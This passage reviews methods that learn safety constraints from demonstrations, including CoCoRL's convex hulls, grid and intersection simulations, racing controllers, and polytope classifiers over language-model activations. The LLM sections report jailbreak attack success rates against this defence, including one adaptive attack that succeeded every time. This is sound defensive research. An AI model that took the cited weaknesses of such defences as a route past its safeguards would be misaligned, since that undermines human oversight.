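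The learner can sometimes rescue conditional value at risk. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev writes it as the smallest value, over all thresholds $t$, of

$$t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-t,\,0)]}{0.05}.$$

For a fixed threshold $t$, this quantity is an expected value, so if all the demonstrators meet the limit with the same $t$, every mixture of them does too. In the example, the quantity is smallest at $t = 1$ for the certain loss and at $t = 0$ for the risky one, and no single threshold brings both down to 1.

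A learner that knows the cost and the risk measure, but not the limit, doesn't need convexity. It can compute the risk of every demonstration and certify any policy whose risk is no higher than the largest one, because the demonstrations are safe and so that risk must be within the limit. This works for any risk measure, including variance, but the learner must be told which cost and risk measure the limit applies to.

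Policies that aren't mixtures have no such protection, even with the occupancy measure as the features. Suppose a run has ten steps, each with a loss of 1 or 0. One policy flips a fair coin at the start and then incurs the loss at every step or at none. Another flips a new coin at every step. Both have the same occupancy measure and an expected loss of 5, but their variances are 25 and 2.5. The chance of losing more than 8 is 50% for the first policy and about 1% for the second. For the guarantee to cover a limit on that probability, the learner would need a feature that records whether each run's total loss exceeded 8, and the state would have to include the running total so that a planner could control the probability.

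### Learned features

Lindner and colleagues list the need for a feature representation in larger problems among their method's main limitations, and leave learning features to future work. Safe demonstrations alone are a poor basis for learning features because they don't show how safe and unsafe behaviour differ. A learner trained only on them could satisfy any objective by giving every policy the same features, and the hull would then certify every policy as safe.

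In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause therefore train on texts labelled safe or unsafe. They treat the language model as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A learned encoder turns the model's internal activations at one layer into 16,384 features, and training pushes most of these towards zero. The learner then fits several flat limits $\phi_k^{\top}\mathbf{f} \le \xi_k$, called facets, so that safe texts meet all of them and unsafe texts break at least one. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activations, instead of a proof that costs are linear.

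This polytope is not the hull of safe examples. Quickhull, which computes a hull's facets, was rejected because it would take far too long for activations with thousands of dimensions. The earlier linear program could test membership without computing facets, but in so many dimensions hardly any new text would fall inside the hull. The classifier covers far more text because it also includes regions with no safe examples, which a guaranteed-safe set could not include.

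The earlier theorem doesn't apply here either, because it concerns a policy's expected totals, while the labels here concern individual texts. Nothing shows that a text is safe when its features are the average of two safe texts' features. Also, the encoder sets negative values to zero, so a region with flat faces in the encoded features can be nonconvex in the model's activations.

The polytopes' measured accuracy falls far short of a guarantee. On a test set covering 14 categories of harm, they classified 80% to 82% of texts correctly for the three models, compared with 83% to 84% for a conventional neural network of similar size. On misinformation, the polytopes classified 72% to 76% of texts correctly.

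The polytopes did better as a defence. When an activation leaves the polytope, the method makes a small change to move it back inside before the model continues. Averaged over nine attacks, this cut the success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. However, one adaptive attack succeeded every time against Qwen2-1.5B, with or without the defence. The encoder's learned features helped Ministral-8B, where attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time without the encoder and 1.7% with it, but they brought no significant improvement for Qwen2-1.5B.

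Chen, As and Krause acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theory. They give a bound on how many labelled examples are enough to learn a polytope, but it assumes a restricted kind of encoder, a polytope that separates safe from unsafe texts perfectly, and a training procedure that finds a solution. Even then, the bound only limits the error rate on texts like those in training. It does not certify any individual text, and an attacker can choose one unlike the training texts.

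*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a few active features. With a separate classifier for each category of harm, two flat limits worked best in 12 of 14 categories for the model Qwen3.5-9B. Fewer limits sometimes reduced accuracy on a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. In the child abuse category, its accuracy was 83% with two limits, compared with 93% with five limits in the original setup.

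They also tried cones, marking texts inside any cone as unsafe and all others as safe. With one classifier for all categories, cones classified 95.6% of texts correctly and flat limits 94.0%. Part of the difference may come from scaling, because they did not normalise the flat limits. Averaged over the categories, cones wrongly flagged fewer safe texts (3.8% against 7.9%) but missed slightly more unsafe ones (5.7% against 5.3%). The missed texts are the ones that matter for a safety guarantee. All these tests used texts similar to the training data, and none involved an adaptive attacker.

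If the cones describe the unsafe texts correctly, the hull of safe examples can contain unsafe points even in these learned features. For example, suppose the unsafe region is a cone in the plane with its tip at (0, 0), opening to the right at 45 degrees on either side of the horizontal axis. The points (1, 2) and (1, −2) are safe because they lie outside the cone, but their midpoint, (1, 0), is inside it.

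## Experiments with hulls built from demonstrations

The proofs do not show how many demonstrations a learner needs in practice, or whether an optimiser can find a good policy inside the hull. Lindner and colleagues examined both questions in simulation in the CoCoRL paper, first circulated in 2023 and published in May 2024. They present most results as curves rather than tables, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

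### Problems with a single state

In the simplest test, the learner picks a single action, a vector of $d$ numbers that are also the action's features. Lindner and colleagues drew the reward and constraint directions at random and set every limit to 1. Each demonstrator took the action that was best for its own reward within the limits, and the learner then chose an action for a new reward. They ran this test 100 times with different random draws.

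Every action the learner chose was safe, but this was guaranteed because, with linear rewards, the learner only repeats the best demonstrated action. Its returns approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew, and it needed more demonstrations in higher dimensions, as expected from the vertex counts.

The number of constraints made no noticeable difference to average return. This does not contradict Theorem 3, which requires more demonstrations when the safe set has more vertices, as it usually does with more constraints. The theorem concerns the chance of any regret, while the test measures average return. Suppose the safe set is a regular polygon, rewards point in random directions, and there are 11 demonstrators. For a square, the chance of some regret is about 4%, and the average regret is about 2.5% of the best reward. For a polygon with 100 sides, the chance is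 about 90%, but the average regret is only about 6%, because a nearby vertex is almost as good as the best one.

### Why an inferred reward is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues show that this reward can fail to capture the constraints as a penalty. This can happen even in the earlier example with one state and two actions, where the only safe policy picks each action half of the time.

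For the fifty-fifty policy to be optimal, both actions must have the same reward. But then every policy is optimal, including the one that always picks the first action and so incurs twice the permitted cost. No other reward helps, because any Markov decision process without constraints has an optimal policy that never randomises. The hull avoids this problem because all the safe demonstrations are at the same point, (½, ½), so the learner certifies only the fifty-fifty policy.

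A penalty shared by several demonstrators can also fail to explain their behavior, even if the learner knows what each of them wants. Suppose one demonstrator values both actions at 1, while another values the first at 0 and the second at 1, and the constraints force both to follow the fifty-fifty policy. Explaining the first demonstrator requires the same penalty for both actions, but explaining the other requires a penalty larger by 1 for the second action, so no single penalty explains both. The extra penalty needed for the second action grows with how much a demonstrator prefers it, even though the constraints are the same for everyone.

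The difficulty arises when limits permit some cost but not too much. When the limit is zero, a large enough penalty works for all demonstrators, provided that costs are never negative, the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded and a policy with zero cost exists.

Lindner and colleagues adapted inverse reinforcement learning in three ways to compare it with CoCoRL. Average IRL infers one reward per demonstrator and adds their average to the new task's reward, in the hope that individual goals cancel out. Shared Reward IRL splits each inferred reward into an individual part and a common penalty. Known Reward IRL receives the demonstrators' true rewards, which CoCoRL does not, and infers only the penalty.

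The experiments also included an idealised imitation learner, which keeps all the demonstrated policies and replays the one that is best for the new reward. Real imitation would have to reconstruct the policies from recordings. This learner has the originals, so its results are an upper limit on what imitation could achieve.

### Grids with limited cells

The second set of tests uses 10 × 10 grids. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, but with probability 0.2 it slips and takes a random action instead. Twenty goal cells give a reward, and four constraints restrict how often the agent may visit ten "limited" cells. Lindner and colleagues solved these problems exactly by linear programming, so a poor optimiser could not distort the results. They ran 100 seeds for each of 26 collection sizes in three settings: the same kind of task, new goal cells, and a grid without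 slipping.

CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings, and its return rose with more demonstrations. The inverse methods came closest to safe behaviour in the first setting but still violated many constraints. Lindner and colleagues conclude that none of these methods learns safe policies. In their plot of the 95th percentile of the constraint values for the first setting, however, Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL are unsafe with few demonstrations but become safe with more, while earning a lower reward. Known Reward IRL earns a high reward but is unsafe. A different way of inferring rewards gave similar results in 3 × 3 grids, with slightly better returns and worse safety.

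In the first two settings, idealised imitation matched CoCoRL's results exactly. This is expected because Lindner and colleagues used the occupancy measure as the features, so the best policy in the hull is no better than the best demonstrator.

Replaying the demonstrations became unsafe when the grid was no longer slippery. In the slippery grid, an agent that steps towards a limited cell reaches it with probability 0.84, which is 0.8 plus a fifth of the remaining 0.2. Without slipping, it reaches the cell every time, which may exceed the limit on visits. CoCoRL can instead look for a new policy whose visits stay within the hull.

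The change of dynamics was favourable for the hull, because an agent that doesn't slip can take a random action with probability 0.2 on purpose and so reproduce how often any demonstrator visited each cell. An agent that slips cannot choose to stop, so a hull from a grid without slipping might contain no policy that a slipping agent can follow.

Even in the favourable direction, policies in the hull cannot in general achieve the best safe return. An agent that tries to stay on a goal cell in the middle of the slippery grid is pushed off 16% of the time, while an agent that doesn't slip can stay indefinitely. Because rewards depend only on the cell, no policy in the hull can earn more than the best demonstrator did while slipping. Extra demonstrations from the slippery grid don't remove this gap.

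Lindner and colleagues describe the features as occupancies of state-action pairs, which also record the intended action. With these features, the hull would usually contain no policy once the slipping stops. Their good results without slipping suggest that the learner effectively counted visits to cells instead. If the demonstrations span fewer dimensions than there are features, the code widens the flat hull by a small tolerance, so policies in the widened hull are guaranteed to be safe only up to an error that depends on that tolerance.

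### A simulated intersection

The driving test uses highway-env, a two-dimensional traffic simulator. A car approaches a four-way intersection, where it can speed up, slow down, turn left or right, or go straight. Four constraints limit how often it may drive too fast (20% of steps), get too close to another car (20%), be in a collision (5%) or be off the road (10%). The simulated drivers differ in their destinations and their preferences for speed and heading. The test again has three settings. In the first, the new tasks resemble the demonstrated ones. In the second, the demonstrators only turn left or right and the learner must go straight. In the third, the demonstrators drive among defensive drivers and the learner among aggressive ones, who leave less distance.

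An exact solution isn't available here, so the learner samples driving controllers with five parameters, ranks them first by constraint violations and then by reward, and samples again around the best ones. If the hull is small, this search sometimes finds no policy inside it. The learner then falls back on a controller that stops before the intersection and stays there, with a return of zero. Lindner and colleagues confirmed that every policy the search found in the hull was truly safe. The return became high with about 200 demonstrations.

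| Setting | CoCoRL | Idealised imitation | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same kind of task | safe, return approaches the best | identical to CoCoRL | many violations |
| Grid, new goals | safe | identical to CoCoRL | unsafe |
| Grid, no slipping | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Intersection, same kind of task | safe, sometimes stands still | safe, higher return | decent return, often unsafe |
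| Intersection, going straight | safe, good return | much lower return | more violations than before |
| Intersection, aggressive drivers | safe, good return | unsafe | often unsafe |

The inverse methods usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but they ignored the speed limit and the distance to other cars, where breaking the rule increases the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the task changed to going straight. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the penalty was no longer the right size, the weakness shown by the two-action example. The inverse methods also took about 20 hours per experiment, compared with 5 for CoCoRL, because they repeatedly optimise a policy while inferring the reward.

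Imitation did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks because it had no search to perform. It could not go straight, since no demonstrator had.

CoCoRL could certify going straight from demonstrations of left and right turns because it used only four of the simulator's nine features, those that record speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. The other five include one for each destination. If the learner had used the destination features, no number of left and right turns would have certified going straight. Lindner and colleagues write that all nine features would also work with more numerous and more diverse demonstrations.

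The figure of 200 demonstrations doesn't test the predicted sample sizes. Theorem 3 assumes that rewards are weighted sums of the learner's features, but these drivers' rewards depend on destination, speed and heading, which are not among those features.

The plain hull probably also made the search harder than necessary. All four features record bad events, yet if every demonstrator speeds in at least 2% of steps, for example, a certified policy must too. The downward extension for harmful features would remove this requirement, and it would also certify standing still if that causes none of the four events. In the experiments, Lindner and colleagues knew independently of the hull that the fallback was safe.

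### What the simulations leave untested

Every demonstration came from an optimised policy that respected the true constraints, so the demonstrators were never unsafe. Each constraint in the driving test capped exactly one of the four features given to the learner, so no relevant feature was missing. The assumptions of the safety theorem therefore held by construction, apart from the error in estimating feature expectations. Such an experiment can reveal a faulty optimiser or too few recorded runs, but it cannot show whether the assumptions hold for human drivers.

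The driving results also come from only five seeds. Five safe runs out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%. The evidence for safety therefore comes mainly from the proof. The experiments are better evidence about returns and the weaknesses of the alternatives.

### Racing with hulls of nearby states

In the best-known physical test of a hull, reported in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2019) gave their controller the limits of the track in advance. They used the hull only to ensure that each plan ended in a state from which the car could continue, as in their earlier work on linear systems.

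One set of experiments used a one-tenth-scale car on an oval track and an L-shaped track. The car first drove two slow laps at a constant 1.2 metres per second. Then, every tenth of a second, the controller planned 12 steps ahead and required the plan to end in the convex hull of 40 stored states, the 20 from each of the two previous laps that were closest along the track to the end of the plan. Lap times fell until they settled after 29 laps. By then the car braked before bends, accelerated out of them and reached a sideways acceleration of nearly 1 g, close to the limit of its grip. Computing a plan took less than 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 90 for an earlier version that approximated the safe set with polynomials. The reported results cover lap times, speeds, accelerations and computing times, but not how often the car crossed a track limit.

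A curved track can invalidate the guarantee in two ways. One is that, in ordinary coordinates, the average of two positions on a bend can lie off the track. Rosolia and Borrelli remove this problem by using the car's distance along the centreline and its offset from it as coordinates. The track limits then become simple bounds on the offset, so the allowed states form a convex set.

The other difficulty is that the car's motion is still not linear in these coordinates. A car at speed $v$, parallel to a centreline with curvature $\kappa$ and at an offset $e$ towards the inside of the bend, advances along the centreline at a rate of $v/(1-\kappa e)$. Suppose two stored laps pass through a bend with a radius of 1 metre, both at 1 metre per second, one 30 centimetres inside the centreline and the other 30 centimetres outside. They advance at 1.43 and 0.77 metres per second, an average of 1.10.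 A car on the centreline at the same speed advances at only 1.00, so it falls behind the average of the two laps, and the proof that the hull is invariant no longer applies.

Reducing the offsets from 30 centimetres to 10 shrinks the gap from about 10% to 1%, which is why hulls of similar states approximate better than one hull of all the states. But the controller selects states only by their distance along the track, so two laps on very different lines still end up in the same hull. The approximation improves as successive laps become more alike.

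Rosolia and Borrelli state that a suitable input exists if the system is linear, or if a linear model describes it well enough across the local hull. They don't prove that the car meets this condition, so the guarantee for linear systems doesn't carry over to the curved track, although the controller worked there. *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control* (2016) defines the safe set as the visited states themselves. This doesn't require linearity, because a car in a visited state can repeat the recorded inputs, as long as it responds exactly as before.

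In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) used convex approximations to compute an invariant safe set from a nonlinear model of the car, rather than from demonstrations. They extended the set during the drive by planning backup trajectories. Their filter checks each steering or acceleration command and replaces any it cannot certify. They tested it on a miniature car driven by a human and by a neural network trained by imitation. The filter needs a model of the car and the track boundaries, which a learner with only safe demonstrations doesn't have.

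### Later comparisons

A brief literature search found no independent test of CoCoRL. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) lists a convex hull in policy space as one of several ways to represent learned constraints, along with sets of safe states and Gaussian processes. Its discussion of earlier work includes no tests of them.

Recent papers mostly compare their methods with other kinds. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested theirs on four simulated navigation and pushing tasks, against inverse constrained reinforcement learning, imitation learning and two algorithms that ignore constraints. They point out that no public collection of human demonstrations exists for this family of tasks, and that existing benchmarks contain recordings of algorithms. This may be one reason nobody seems to have tested the hull on human behaviour.

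In Yang and Sibai's experiments, an existing method located an obstacle correctly but marked as unsafe part of the region the experts had visited. A hull can't make this mistake because it contains every state the experts visited, but it could wrongly certify the obstacle as safe, as in the pillar example.

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* includes a reference test in which the learner knows the car's exact dynamics. From one optimal demonstration, the learner inferred a clearance of 57.2 centimetres, compared with a true clearance of 58.8. The estimate is less than 3% too low, but a planner that relied on it could pass 1.6 centimetres too close.

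The robot-arm method *DEMONSTRATE* does not use a convex hull, but it requires more structured data. For each example task, it learns the objective from near-optimal demonstrations that the unsafe region did not influence, and the constraint from others that had to avoid the region. A hull could be built from both kinds without labels to distinguish them.

The closest successor to CoCoRL no longer uses a hull, so it doesn't test one. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, which As wrote with two of CoCoRL's authors, Chen and Krause, fits a polytope to texts labelled safe or unsafe. In a test on attack prompts, the polytope classified 91%, 91% and 84% of examples correctly for three models, while a neural network of similar size reached 97%, 93% and 88%. The polytope was nevertheless the better defence when used to correct the model's internal activations. The rate of successful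 attacks fell quickly as the number of facets rose from one to about 20 or 30, and then levelled off. Under many attacks, the corrections also made one model, Ministral-8B, produce incoherent text.
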